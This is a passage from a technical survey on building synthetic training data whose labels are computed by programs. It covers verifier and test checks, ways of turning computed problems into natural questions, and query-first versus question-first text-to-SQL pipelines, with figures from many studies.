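A language model that writes the environment can also oversimplify the task. In *InternBootcamp*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to write environments from task descriptions. In 221 of 228 attempts, its reasoning included phrases about simplifying the task. Initially, 33 of the 228 programs could produce only a few special problems, and this number fell to 14 after three rounds of feedback from running the code.

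Model-written tests for code also have high error rates. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs wrongly rejected the known correct repair. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 write tests for 7,538 contest problems. The tests wrongly accepted 3.7% of incorrect programs and wrongly rejected 14.1% of correct ones. Four existing test collections rejected 25.8% to 46.3% of the correct programs. Zhou and colleagues trace many such rejections to invalid inputs, which can crash a correct program or make it return an unexpected result.

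### Checks that catch these errors

Running the code is the check that takes the least compute. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* discards any chain step that crashes, returns nothing or takes more than two seconds. But a program that quickly returns 25 for the example grid passes this check even if 25 is the wrong answer.

A better test uses cases whose correct verdict is already known. *RoMA* (2026), which generates simulated robot tasks, tests that each model-written success check fails at the start of the task, passes when the goal is complete, and fails on near misses such as a half-finished job. These tests flagged a faulty check in 12.9% of reports, and the pipeline revised 20.1% of the environments as a result. A verifier for grid routes could be tested the same way with an empty reply, the route that costs 24, the legal route that costs 25, and a low-cost route with an illegal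 diagonal step. The verifier should accept only the route that costs 24.

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), researchers tuned a verifier on altered outputs from one set of tasks, then tested it on 1,200 cases from 100 new tasks. It accepted three invalid outputs and rejected six valid ones, an error rate of 0.75%. However, the same procedure produced the alterations in both sets, so the error rate does not cover kinds of mistakes that the procedure never generates.

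Brute force supplies known answers automatically. For the grid, a second program can list every route, add up the cells and take the smallest total. Even a 7×7 grid has only 924 routes, and the listing program doesn't use the table of running totals, so a mistake in the table is unlikely to affect it. The test inputs still have to be large enough to expose the bug. No 2×2 grid would reveal the short-sighted solver, but this 3×3 grid does:

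```
1 2 8
3 9 9
1 1 1
```

The short-sighted solver goes right, right, down and down, for a total of 21. Brute force finds the route down the left edge and along the bottom, for a total of 7.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to new contest problems. A model writes a question, a fast solution and a slow brute-force solution, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the two solutions agree on every test. This check discarded 27% of the questions and raised the share with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%. Out of 100 drafts, about 86 started with a correct fast solution, and about 69 of the 73 kept had one. The check therefore removed about ten of the 14 faulty drafts, but also about 17 sound ones, presumably because the brute-force program was wrong or too slow. The model couldn't solve about 4% of the questions that passed, though other models or people could, so the method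 can produce labels for problems too hard for the model that wrote them.

Two programs from the same model may misread a problem in the same way, and comparing them won't expose the error, even if one uses brute force. *SCALER* reduces this risk by running several independent solutions to each contest problem and requiring them to agree on new inputs. Disagreement indicates either an invalid input or a problem with more than one answer. The pipeline produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 suitable problems.

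Solve rates, which He and colleagues used to calibrate difficulty, can also reveal faulty environments. Li and colleagues measured them with a 32-billion-parameter model, and then inspected environments by hand:

| Share of answers accepted | Semantic errors | Oversimplified | No obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 86.8% | 0% | 13.2% |
| 3% to 85% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| 85% or more | 0% | 100% | 0% |

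The filter kept the middle group, and nearly one in five of those environments still had a semantic error. In the grid example, if the short-sighted solver found the lowest cost on four grids in ten, a model that solved every grid correctly would score 40%, so the task would look moderately hard. A solver that returned 0 on every grid would be easy to spot.

If program errors are 18.8% instead of the 2% in the earlier illustration, the bound on wrong labels rises to 22.8%, and program-first generation is no longer guaranteed to beat a writer that is right 90% of the time. The real share of wrong labels is probably lower, since an environment with an error can still label many of its instances correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025. But the figure shows that replacing prose answers with model-written code is not enough without stronger checks.

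*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* uses the solve rate in the opposite way, keeping an environment only if the verifier accepts more than 95% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers across several attempts at each of 20 instances. This agreement is good evidence that the question, solver and verifier all describe the same problem. The filter also selects easy environments, which Li and colleagues would have thrown out as oversimplified. That is acceptable here because the method later makes the questions harder by chaining environments.

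The remaining option is a judge model that reads the code and the question and may notice a missing rule that no test covers. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which generates practice websites for AI agents, a single model checked and repaired each site using about 42,000 tokens. Afterwards, only 70.4% of the tasks on the sites could be completed. Adding more judges brings back the problem of shared errors. *Checking the Checkers* found that nine frontier judges together were worth about two independent votes.

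*Veritas* (2026) therefore treats a judge's objection as a lead to investigate. In an audit of evaluation code for 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines, one model reported faults and another tried to refute them. Of 715 reports that cited real code, 158 survived. *Veritas* counted a fault as confirmed only after a counterexample had been run against the verifier. In one case, the verifier checked for five text patterns to establish that a script performed a particular statistical analysis, but a single line of code that never ran matched all five. Expert-built benchmarks had similar faults. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line problems, the tests for six of 66 tasks accepted a deliberately corrupted result.

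## Turning the computed problem into a natural question

Running a correct program on a valid input produces a label, but the model in training still needs a question. Developers can write a fixed template by hand, have a language model write the template, or have a model write new text for every instance. Writing new text for every instance produces the most varied and natural questions, but it also gives the model the most chances to change the problem that the program solved.

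### Templates

In a fixed template, like those used for the *CLEVR* scenes and the school mathematics of Saxton and colleagues, only the blanks change, so no question can omit a rule or add one. By reading the template and some filled-in examples, a reviewer can check almost all the wording of a million questions. The drawback, which Saxton and colleagues accepted, is that all those questions share one phrasing.

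A mistake in a template affects every problem generated from it. *RESYN* (He et al.) includes the template that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the grid problem. It reads "Find minimum cost path from top-left to bottom-right (only right/down moves)", followed by the numbers and the answer format. Without the rule in brackets, a reader could reasonably take the diagonal route that costs 7.

However, the template never defines the cost. The solver counts the first cell, but a reader might reasonably treat each number as the cost of entering a cell, so that the starting cell is free, and answer 22. Claude had checked sample questions for missing information, but this template still passed. Claude may have assumed the definition because the textbook version counts both ends.

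This ambiguity probably does little harm in RLVR. Every instance counts the first cell, so a model that sometimes answers 24 will learn the convention from its rewards. If a language model reworded each instance and only some versions counted the first cell, a label that always counted it would be wrong for the others, and training would penalize correct answers to them.

Lai and colleagues get less stilted templates from existing word problems, but the model that writes them may leave one of the original numbers in the text. Suppose the template for the hobbies problem still contained "157 students" while the program drew a new group size of 183, with 42 video-game players and 25 volleyball players. A reader would work out 157 − 42 − 25 − 50 = 40 hikers, but the label would be 66. Lai and colleagues catch this error by checking that the template and the program use the same variables. Training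 without this check lowered the average score on four unfamiliar tests from 44.0% to 39.0%.

They also had a model paraphrase the templates. Removing the paraphrases lowered the same average to 41.3%, but raised accuracy on familiar problems with new numbers from 86.1% to 87.6%. Varied phrasing therefore seems to help more with unfamiliar questions than with familiar ones, though the differences are small.

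### Rewriting every instance

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) generated school mathematics problems from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling equations, and solved them with code. GPT-4 then turned each set of equations into a word problem, using a prompt with two hand-worded examples of the same skill and, where a story made sense, one of 188 themes such as "Pirate ship". Mishra and colleagues chose a model over templates for its fluid and varied language, but acknowledge that the words are therefore not guaranteed to match the equations.

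The model can drop a condition, as in the grid example, or change one. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built puzzles from logical formulas and asked whether all the conditions in a puzzle can hold at once. One formula required that if a Dr. Brown had project 0, Dr. Brown also had project 1. GPT-4o wrote instead that if Dr. Brown did not have project 0, Dr. Brown had project 1. This wrongly rules out having neither project and allows having project 0 without project 1.

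Everyday words can also be less precise than the logic they express. Wei and colleagues show a condition worded as "either" one thing "or" another. The "or" in the formula allows both, but many readers take "either … or" to mean exactly one. If a puzzle says that either Alice or Bob plays jazz, that Alice plays jazz, and that Bob plays jazz, it has a solution under the formula but not under the stricter reading.

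A story can add conditions that are not in the formula. For example, readers know that a musician can't be on two stages at once, and may apply that knowledge to a puzzle whose formula treats the two performances as independent. To prevent this, *SATBench* includes a statement in the prompt that the scenario imposes no rules of its own. This keeps the label correct but makes the question sound less natural.

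Some pipelines reduce the risk by giving the model less to do at each step. In one, GPT-4o invented a background and matched each variable to a fact in the story before wording the conditions. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which alters existing logic puzzles, the model revises one sentence at a time and sees the original sentence with its symbolic form. If the original puts the blue book to the right of the yellow one and the new form puts it to the left, the model only has to change "right" to "left". The model is less likely to drop a condition this way, but the new puzzle will read much like the old one.

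The prompts in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training DeepSeek-V4 models, instead specify what may vary. When a model words an optimisation problem, it may change the industry, the person who needs the answer, the planning horizon and the names, but it must keep the coefficients, the bounds and the relations between quantities. It must also leave out the optimal value and the solution, because a model that can see the answer may reveal it in the question.

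### From programming contest to exam question

Researchers at Peking University and Alibaba's Qwen team describe a pipeline called MIMIC in *The Imitation Game*. It starts from 10,008 problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, each with a solution that passed the site's tests. The pipeline tries to remove every sign of a problem's origin because, according to the paper, a model that sees a contest statement tends to recall contest code instead of reasoning.

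1. **Strip the problem.** Qwen3.5-27B removes the story and keeps the task. A tale about two rabbits hopping towards each other in a park becomes a request for the smallest whole number t, zero or more, for which x + at = y − bt, or −1 if there is none.
2. **Set it in a passage.** The pipeline picks a passage from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, that suits the kind of reasoning involved. A problem about precise calculation gets a passage with concrete figures, and one about following rules gets a passage that describes a process. The model rewrites the task as an exam question set in the world of the passage. It may not use variable names or programming terms, and it has to put every number in the prose, include some irrelevant detail and avoid naming the underlying formula. Each problem gets 20 such versions, for about 200,000 questions in all.
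3. **Smooth the join.** First drafts often copied a long stretch of the passage and then switched abruptly to the exercise. A second prompt turns the two parts into one story, which shortened the questions by about 35% on average.
4. **Add new inputs.** A model reads the accepted solution, looks for points where the code takes different branches, and designs 20 inputs. Five are small, five target particular branches, and ten are random draws that follow set patterns, such as a list with one very large value. The accepted solution computes the answers, and the model rewrites the story around the new values.

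One contest problem asks for the lowest and highest total cost when each type of item gets a different price. In its exam version, county officials assign grants of different sizes to butterfly species according to how often each appeared in a survey. If a new input had eight species instead of six, the rewrite would have to add two names, two grant amounts and more survey entries, and correct every sentence that mentioned six. Any missed detail would leave a contradiction in the question.

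The inputs were hard enough without being large. The random ones had at most about 50 elements. On problems rated 2400 or higher, which are among the hardest, the tested model got 28.0% of the random inputs right, compared with 24.1% of the contests' own tests and 48.4% of the small inputs.

The prompts require that a reader can recover the exact input from the story, but *The Imitation Game* reports no audit of whether readers can. Before writing a solution, the pipeline compares a program's output with the stored answer. Both come from running code, so the comparison can't detect errors in the story's wording.

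A later step may remove some errors by accident. For reinforcement learning, the pipeline keeps only questions that the untrained model gets right on one to seven of eight attempts. This removes any question worded so badly that no attempt reaches the label. But the selection also favors questions that the model solves about half the time, and an ambiguous question can have the same success rate. If the model answered the grid question with 24 four times and 22 four times, the question would be among those the selection favors most.

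### The four-format test

MIMIC tested whether a problem's wording changes how a model solves it by giving a model problems in four formats and recording how often it answered correctly and how often it tried to write code while reasoning. In the free format, a model wrote the final question without constraints.

| Format | Accuracy | Replies that attempted code | Accuracy of replies without code |
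|---|---|---|---|
| Original contest statement | 23.8% | 38.7% | 27.2% |
| Stripped to the task | 34.4% | 29.9% | 36.0% |
| Fused with a passage | 42.2% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Written freely | 61.8% | 0.8% | 62.0% |

The model is given as Qwen3-32B in the text but Qwen3-8B in the table's caption, so it isn't clear which one produced these scores. If one model produced the scores for all four versions, the comparison between formats still holds.

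The large fall in code-writing is good evidence that the stories hide the problems' contest origin, but it explains less of the gain in accuracy than *The Imitation Game* suggests. On stripped problems, accuracy was 34.4% overall and 36.0% for replies without code. If every reply had avoided code and done as well as those replies, accuracy would have risen by only 1.6 points, whereas fusing the problem with a passage raised it by 7.8 points.

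The gain also depends on difficulty. For problems rated below 1200, accuracy was lower on the fused version than on the stripped one (48.6% against 55.1%). For problems rated 2000 or higher, it was much higher (40.6% against 24.4%). The researchers think that hard problems lead the model to recall code and that a story prevents this. Alternatively, some stories may have had simpler inputs, which could matter because a contest problem that needs a clever algorithm at full size may be easy to work out by hand for six items. The drop on easy problems could come from distracting detail or from wording errors, and the test can't separate them.

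The free questions were the easiest by a wide margin, which the researchers attribute to simple, stereotyped test cases. They don't explain how these questions got their labels. The nearest clue is that the prompt for setting a problem in a passage requires a hidden field containing the input for the accepted solution. If the free questions used the same field, their labels were computed and the model had picked easy numbers. If a model wrote the answers, the 61.8% partly measures how often two models agree. The result is consistent with the drift towards easy questions in free-form data, but it isn't a clean comparison of computed and model-written labels.

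### Checking the wording

The fastest check is to search the story for the numbers. Code can confirm that all 16 grid values appear in order, using very little compute, but this check would not catch a story that left out the rule about moves. Wei and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare the finished puzzle with the formula and look for missing or additional conditions. GPT-4o had also worded the puzzle, so it could repeat its own misreading.

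A stronger check translates the question back into a program. In *MathCAMPS*, GPT-4 wrote equations for the word problem without seeing the originals, guided by the same hand-worded examples in reverse order. Code then solved these equations, and the pipeline dropped the problem if the answer differed from the stored one. Translating a question is often easier than solving it, so a model that would make a mistake solving a 7×7 grid can still write the question as a program for a computer to solve.

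In *OptMATH*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this check on optimisation problems, such as choosing production quantities that minimise cost. DeepSeek-V3 described each problem in a randomly chosen business setting, criticised its draft and revised it once. A second model, which the team had fine-tuned for the purpose, turned the text back into code for an optimisation solver. The pipeline kept a problem only if the new code gave the same optimal value as the original, which removed about 40% of the first 120,000 questions.

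Wording errors don't account for all of the 40% of problems rejected, because the translator also makes mistakes. Lu and colleagues filtered the rejected problems again and turned the sound, difficult ones into a benchmark. Their best model later scored only 34.7% on it. The first filter therefore discards some of the most useful questions.

Matching answers also don't prove that the two problems are the same, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the grid story leaves out the rule about moves, and the translator writes a solver that allows steps up, down, left and right. The cheapest route in the example still costs 24, so the question passes, as it would for every grid of that size. A route that goes up or left can cost less than all the others only if the grid is at least 5×5, and the two lowest difficulty levels in *RESYN* use 3×3 and 4×4 grids.

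Since the translation is a program, a pipeline could run both programs on many new inputs, including larger grids, and compare all the answers. Under this reading, that would expose the missing rule, unless the translator had filled in the rule from the textbook problem without flagging it.

Comparing answers can be a weak check when few answers are possible. In *SATBench*, GPT-4o translated each puzzle back into a formula, and a solver checked whether the new formula and the original were both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. With only two possible outcomes, a puzzle with one of 20 conditions reversed could easily pass.

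Solver agreement checks a question without the translation step. In *RV-Syn* (2025), a program computes the answer, a model words the problem and writes a solution, and the pipeline discards the item if the two answers differ. This works for any question a model can attempt, but like a unanimous vote among solvers, it discards many sound hard questions. If 12 of 100 hard questions have wording errors and the solver gets 30% of the sound ones right, a filter that catches all 12 faulty questions also discards about 62 sound ones and keeps about 26.

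A model's own claim that it preserved the meaning is weaker evidence than any of these. *SLAI T-Rex* has the writer return a structured self-check with each problem, but doesn't count it as validation.

### How often the wording is wrong

People have to read the questions to measure the error rate, so the samples are small. Mishra and colleagues checked 245 unfiltered problems by hand. In 30 of them, or 12.2%, the answer to the word problem differed from the computed answer. Translating back removed 25 of the 30, along with seven sound problems. They report that 210 of the remaining 215 were faithful. Removing 32 problems should leave 213, not 215, but the error rate is about 2.3% either way.

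| Source | Material | Model that wrote the questions | Errors before checks | Errors after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | School mathematics | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | Logic puzzles | GPT-4o | Not reported | 3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Optimisation problems | DeepSeek-V3 | Not reported | 0.4% |

Wei and colleagues' figure comes from 100 puzzles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. It also appears to count whole puzzles rather than individual conditions. The puzzles average 20.6 conditions, so if 3% of conditions were wrong, nearly half of the puzzles would contain an error. Lu and colleagues' figure is the most precise because they inspected 1% of their dataset, probably between 1,500 and 2,000 problems. They don't say how strictly the reviewers judged equivalence, and some of their questions left it unclear whether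 a quantity had to be a whole number. When they tested models, they accepted the answer under either assumption.

A program-first pipeline that reworded every school mathematics problem with GPT-4 and skipped the checks would have had a 12.2% error rate from the wording step alone, compared with the 10% of questions mislabelled by free-form generation in the earlier illustration. After filtering, the error rates are low enough to preserve most of the advantage of a computed answer. All three models used for wording date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on the same material, but developers also use them to word longer and more complicated problems.

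### Measuring naturalness

Researchers accept these risks to get questions that sound more natural, but the evidence for that benefit is much weaker than the evidence for the risks. Mishra and colleagues praise GPT-4's fluent wording but don't score it. Wei and colleagues list *SATBench* as free of templates, but that describes how they made the puzzles, not how the puzzles read. The puzzles average 555 words, and one that long with a list of about 20 conditions can still read like a template.

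Other measures are indirect. Lu and colleagues report the lengths of their questions, the spread of industries they cover, and a map in which similar questions lie close together. A long question may be padded, and a map of topics would look equally varied if every question were written in the same stiff style. *The Imitation Game* reports that its second pass shortened the questions by 35%, but a shorter question isn't always more natural.

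The rate of code-writing is more informative because it measures how a model responds to the text. It showed that removing the story from a contest problem wasn't enough to hide its origin. But the rate was below 1% for both the fused and free formats, so it can't distinguish good stories from poor ones. It also can't be used to judge questions that never came from a programming contest.

Mishra and colleagues tested a related concern, that GPT-4's style might make the questions easier for OpenAI's models. They had Claude 3 Opus write a set one-tenth the size, and GPT-4o still scored higher on it than Claude 3 Opus did. This suggests that the writer's style didn't explain GPT-4o's lead, but it doesn't show that either model's style resembles a person's.

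A more direct test would mix generated questions with human-written ones and ask readers to pick out the generated ones. The same readers could restate each task in their own words, which would also measure wording errors. The MIMIC prompts call for questions that look as if they came from a human exam, but the researchers report no such test.

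## Questions over tables, databases and tools

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question about a database into an SQL query. Some developers who make training data for it write the query first, run it and then write the question. Others write the question first because they think starting from a query produces questions nobody would ask.

The order matters more here than in arithmetic because the program itself is often the label. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?", where the query counts the rows in an Orders table whose year is 2023.

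Most comparisons use one of two human-made benchmarks. Spider has 10,181 questions on 200 databases, and BIRD has 12,751 on 95 larger ones. The usual score, execution accuracy, is the share of questions on which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query. The best published score on BIRD's test set was 81.67% when Dave and colleagues wrote their survey. BIRD's reference queries are often wrong, as Zhu and Kang's corrections showed, so a gap of a point or two between scores means little.

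### Starting from the query

The argument for writing the query first is that a query has one meaning, while a question may have several. To write a question from a query, a model only has to describe what the query does. Doing the reverse requires it to settle what the question means and find the right columns among dozens. The training data is supposed to teach that same skill, so a question-first pipeline is limited by the writer model's own ability, as free-form generation usually is.

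The largest query-first dataset is SynSQL-2.5M, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OMNISQL*, made entirely with open language models.

1. A model reads a table from the web, imagines a business that might keep such data, and designs a database for it. A second pass adds missing columns and links between tables. About 20,000 filtered web tables yielded 16,583 databases.
2. For each database, a model writes 300 queries. The prompt gives it the tables, some stored values, a complexity level and the number of columns to return. The pipeline runs every query, drops those that fail or take too long, and keeps one query of each pattern. About half of the five million queries remained.
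3. A model explains each query and then words it as a question in one of nine styles, such as formal, vague or conversational. It writes eight versions, and the pipeline keeps the one most similar to the other seven.
4. A model writes eight step-by-step solutions, each ending in a query. The pipeline runs these queries, groups the solutions by result, and takes one from the largest group.

The nine styles show how easily wording can change a query. Li and colleagues illustrate them with versions of much the same request about students. The formal version asks for students older than 18, while the vague version asks for "older students" and comes with a note that this means 18 or over. Only the vague version includes students who are exactly 18.

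The fourth step also weakens the claim that the query came first. Li and colleagues noticed that the query at the end of a solution sometimes differed from the original and, when it did, often fitted the question better. The final label is therefore the query that most of the solutions, which were generated from the question, ended with. This repairs some wording errors but brings back the shared mistakes that weaken voting.

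In *SQLForge*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025) parse about 18,000 queries from Spider and BIRD into trees, then replace table names, columns and values with labelled blanks. They swap branches between trees to get new patterns. GPT-4 fills in the blanks to make a query about a subject such as advertising, designs a database to fit the query, and finally writes the question. In one of the 25,000 resulting items, the question is which ten campaigns got the most clicks.

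The query for that item adds up clicks by campaign name, although the database also gives each campaign its own number. Suppose two campaigns are both called "Summer sale", with 60 and 50 clicks, and a third called "Launch" has 100. The query puts "Summer sale" first with 110, but "Launch" has the most clicks of any campaign. The mistake would not change the result on a database where every campaign name is unique.

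In *RINGSQL*, Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) leave less of the work to a model. They wrote 32 templates and generators by hand, covering tasks from simple lookups to comparisons between groups over time. Each template uses placeholders such as "an entity" and "a numeric attribute", which a script maps to the tables and columns of a particular database, so one template works on any database. The program chooses the entity, then its attributes, then real values from the table, and may add a random filter. Ordinary code turns the filled template into SQL and fills in a matching question. In the last step, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrases the question, given its original wording, the query and a description of the database.

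The stiff version of each question helps the model keep to the query. An automatic scorer rated questions written with it 75.1 out of 100 for consistency, compared with 54.5 when a model saw only the query and the database's structure. The comparison is biased towards the method, however, because the scorer measured consistency against the stiff questions, and a model that had read them would stay closer to them.

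The naturalness scores are harder to interpret. The stiff questions scored 53.6, the rephrased ones 89.3, and questions a model wrote without a template 91.8. Human-written questions scored only 79.0 for Spider and 83.8 for BIRD. Sterbentz and colleagues explain that the human annotators cared more about covering many kinds of query than about phrasing. Even so, scores that rank model-written questions above human ones can't establish that the former sound human.

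### The case for starting from the question

In contrast, *DSQG-Syn* (2025) has a model first write questions suited to the database's field, following a set of question types that cover the main SQL operations, and then derives the queries. It argues that when a program picks tables and columns at random, many of the resulting queries have nothing to do with what people in that field want to know, and the wording step can't fix this. For the Orders table, a random generator might produce a query for the average amount of all orders whose ID number is above 5,000 and whose customer number is even. The label would be correct, but a model trained on many such questions would be learning to handle requests it will never receive.

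Guo and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that earlier query-first methods followed the SQL too closely and produced questions that did not reflect how people ask. They still generate the query first, but they show the wording model the whole database design so that it can infer the query's purpose. Li and colleagues made a similar concession when they limited the number of columns a query returns, because real questions usually ask for one or two things. Their queries return one column with probability 0.6 and two columns with probability 0.24.

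Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of the order in *Skeletons Matter*. They used the same kind of pipeline to produce 10,000 items in each order, added each set to BIRD's training data, and fine-tuned two sizes of the same model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEMANTICAGENT*, and Guo and colleagues also compare methods that differ in order, but those methods differ in other ways too. All scores below are execution accuracy on BIRD's public development set and are comparable only within a row.

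| Study | Model trained | Question first | Query first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.8% | 59.6% |
| Ji and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | 52.5% | 56.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 66.0% | 63.7% |

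In Ji and colleagues' test, each order did better once, by 12 and 14 questions out of 1,534. These gaps are too small to show which order is better.

The query-first method's 4.4-point lead in the third row can't be credited to order alone, because the two methods differ in other ways. The question-first method had GPT-4 invent a database, a question and a query with no template to follow. When Guo and colleagues removed the database design from their own method's inputs, its score fell from 56.9% to 53.9%, so the database design accounts for most of the lead.

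The last three rows compare SemanticAgent, which writes the question first, with OmniSQL's method, which writes the query first. SemanticAgent also builds a store of knowledge about each database and checks its items against that store, so its lead is weak evidence for writing the question first.

Other choices mattered more than the order. Ji and colleagues' main method finds the query patterns the model gets wrong, then makes new items from those patterns, starting with the query. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.4% and the 14-billion one 65.1%, higher than with either order without this targeting. With 10,000 random items from SynSQL-2.5M, which is also query-first data, the smaller model scored only 51.9%, below the 57.5% it reached with no synthetic data. This may be partly because Ji and colleagues built their items on BIRD's databases, whereas SynSQL-2.5M uses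 invented ones.

Results with RLVR are similar. Sterbentz and colleagues trained four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, separately on 5,000 items from each of several datasets and averaged their scores over six test sets. Without this training the average was 67.2%. SENSE, a question-first dataset, lowered it to 64.4%, and two samples of SynSQL-2.5M lowered it to 65.3% and 66.0%. RingSQL items raised it to 69.8%, slightly more than the 68.5% reached with human-written items from either Spider or BIRD. The two query-first sources, RingSQL and SynSQL-2.5M, therefore differ more from each other than SynSQL-2.5M differs from SENSE.

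The choice of tests probably explains part of RingSQL's lead. Its items use Spider's databases, its prompt includes example questions from Spider, and five of the six test sets are Spider or variants of it. But RingSQL also led the synthetic datasets on BIRD, where it had no such advantage, except for a tie with one SynSQL-2.5M sample on one of the four models.

Li and colleagues report a much larger gap, with their data adding 8.8 points on BIRD and SENSE's adding 1.3. They attribute SENSE's small gain largely to its writing the question first. But their 8.8 points include the gain from adding written solutions to the human-made training items. Those solutions alone raised the score from 55.1% to 59.6%, and the synthetic data then raised it to 63.9%, a gain of 4.3 points. The two teams also trained different models on different amounts of data.

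### Queries that run and mean nothing

Both orders rely on running the query to catch mistakes, but this catches only some of them. Gao and colleagues give the example of AVG(CDSCode) in a database of Californian schools. A CDS code is a 14-digit number that identifies a school, so an average of these codes is meaningless, but the query still runs because the database allows it. The first three codes shown for one table, 10101080000000, 10101080109991 and 10101080111682, average to 10101080073891, which looks like another code.

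As with a buggy solver, the label is right only if the question's wording matches what the query computes. If a query averages school codes, a question about the average school code has the right label, though nobody would ask it, while a more natural question about the average test score has the wrong one. The more a model rewords a strange query to sound reasonable, the more likely the question is to no longer match the query.

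A query can also give the right result by luck. To find how many customers ordered something in 2023, a query has to count different customers, but one that counts orders returns the same number if nobody ordered twice that year. In RLVR, the verifier would reward both. Spider's stricter score, test-suite accuracy, is measured by running the queries on several versions of the database, so a query that is right by luck on one is likely to fail on another.

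A stored query that returns nothing matches any other query that returns nothing, even one with an impossible filter. Sterbentz and colleagues therefore ran every stored query and used only those that returned a result.

SemanticAgent adds checks on meaning. First, a model reads the database's structure and some of its rows and records its inferences in six stages: the basic structure, the rules of the field, the type of each column, its meaning, the limits on each table, and how the tables relate. For example, it notes that a school code identifies a school and links records across tables. A model then writes a question and a short rationale, followed by the query. A checking step runs the query and compares it with the record to find faults such as a join that doesn't follow a real link or an average over a column of identifiers. If it finds one, the pipeline looks up the relevant entry,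 corrects the item and checks again.

Making about 99,000 items this way took roughly 2,880 GPU-hours, 74.3% of which went to checking and correcting. Models trained on these items outscored models trained on OmniSQL-style data by 1.4 to 2.6 points on BIRD and by 0.6 to 3.4 points on the small SQLite part of Spider 2.0, a set of harder problems from companies' databases.

Better agreement between question and query may not be the reason. Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, the model that had generated SemanticAgent's data, to judge whether each query that ran matched its question. On BIRD's databases, it accepted 91.3% of SemanticAgent's items and 97.4% of OmniSQL's. On Spider 2.0's databases, it accepted 72.2% of SemanticAgent's and 90.4% of OmniSQL's.

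Gao and colleagues argue that the second comparison is unfair because only 35.3% of OmniSQL's queries ran there, probably the simple ones, compared with 63.1% of SemanticAgent's. The combined rates partly support them, since about 46% of SemanticAgent's queries both ran and matched, against about 32% of OmniSQL's. But developers discard queries that fail to run, and among the rest, this judge would label more than a quarter of SemanticAgent's as mismatched, against only a tenth of OmniSQL's. The explanation also doesn't apply to BIRD, where more than 90% of both methods' queries ran. SemanticAgent's queries were also more complex and more varied, which may have helped the trained models more than the checks did.

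### Computed answers from tables

When the label is a value from a table instead of a query, the method is closer to the grid problem. *V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) is a test of financial reasoning built this way. A program makes up plausible accounts for 15 companies from 2020 to 2025, in which costs, for example, are a reasonable share of revenue. It then builds a tree of calculations. The ends of the branches are table cells, and each join is an operation such as a subtraction, a ratio or a growth rate. The program tracks what kind of quantity each cell holds, so it never multiplies a year by a sum of money, which SQL allows.

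One tree subtracts the cost of goods sold from a company's revenue to get gross profit, then subtracts operating expenses to get operating income. The program computes the result and builds the question from templates, working up from the cells. It can then add typing errors or informal phrasing without changing the answer.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions can still be ambiguous. For instance, a subtraction becomes "the difference between" two quantities. If a company's costs exceed its revenue, the program returns a negative number, while a reader might reasonably give a positive one.

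Because the program tracks which cells it used, it can also damage the others without changing the answer. Emptying cells irrelevant to the question cut the accuracy of Gemma-31B, an open Google model, from 97.6% to 59.0%. Its accuracy also fell on longer calculations, from 85.0% on questions with six steps to 55.0% on those with eight.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested whether models read a table or answer from memory. They took a database of football players, clubs and transfers and made a second version with false facts, such as a wrong capital for a country or a different stadium for a club. They swapped values within each category, so every false value was still a valid one. They changed related fields, such as a country's name and code, together and kept the links between tables the same.

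GPT-5.5 drafted the question templates, and people reviewed them. A program then computed the answer and picked out the supporting rows for each version of the database. The 214 templates gave 428 questions in matched pairs. Free-form generation would be a poor choice here because the model writing the answers might rely on memory too.

GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to read one cell. On the false version, its accuracy was 10.1 points lower when it had to combine tables and 18.9 points lower when it also had to work out which rows mattered, for example by ordering transfers by date. The wording still caused at least one error, in which another model found the right cell but thought the question was whether the word "confederation" appeared in it.

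Both sets are tests, but Larsen and colleagues also ran a small training experiment with V-FiLLM questions. They kept 608 model-written solutions that reached the computed answer, and fine-tuning on these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 73 to 77 out of 90. They chose the best of eight settings using those same 90 questions, so part of the gain may be luck. Wang and Liu ran no training, but they cite an earlier method, Tenet, that uses SQL and altered tables to make training examples for checking claims against data.

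The same approach works for charts. A question about a chart may require an average or a growth rate over many points, and a model that reads the points off a picture and calculates in prose can make mistakes at either stage. *ChartM3* (2025), a set of chart questions made for training, uses code to produce the data, draw the chart and compute the statistics behind the answers. The answers are therefore based on the same data used to draw the chart.

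### Tool calls before the request

A tool is a function that a language model can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a currency converter. Many requests need several calls, with the result of one used as an input to the next. For example, answering "When will my last order arrive?" might take one call to find the order and another to look up its delivery date.

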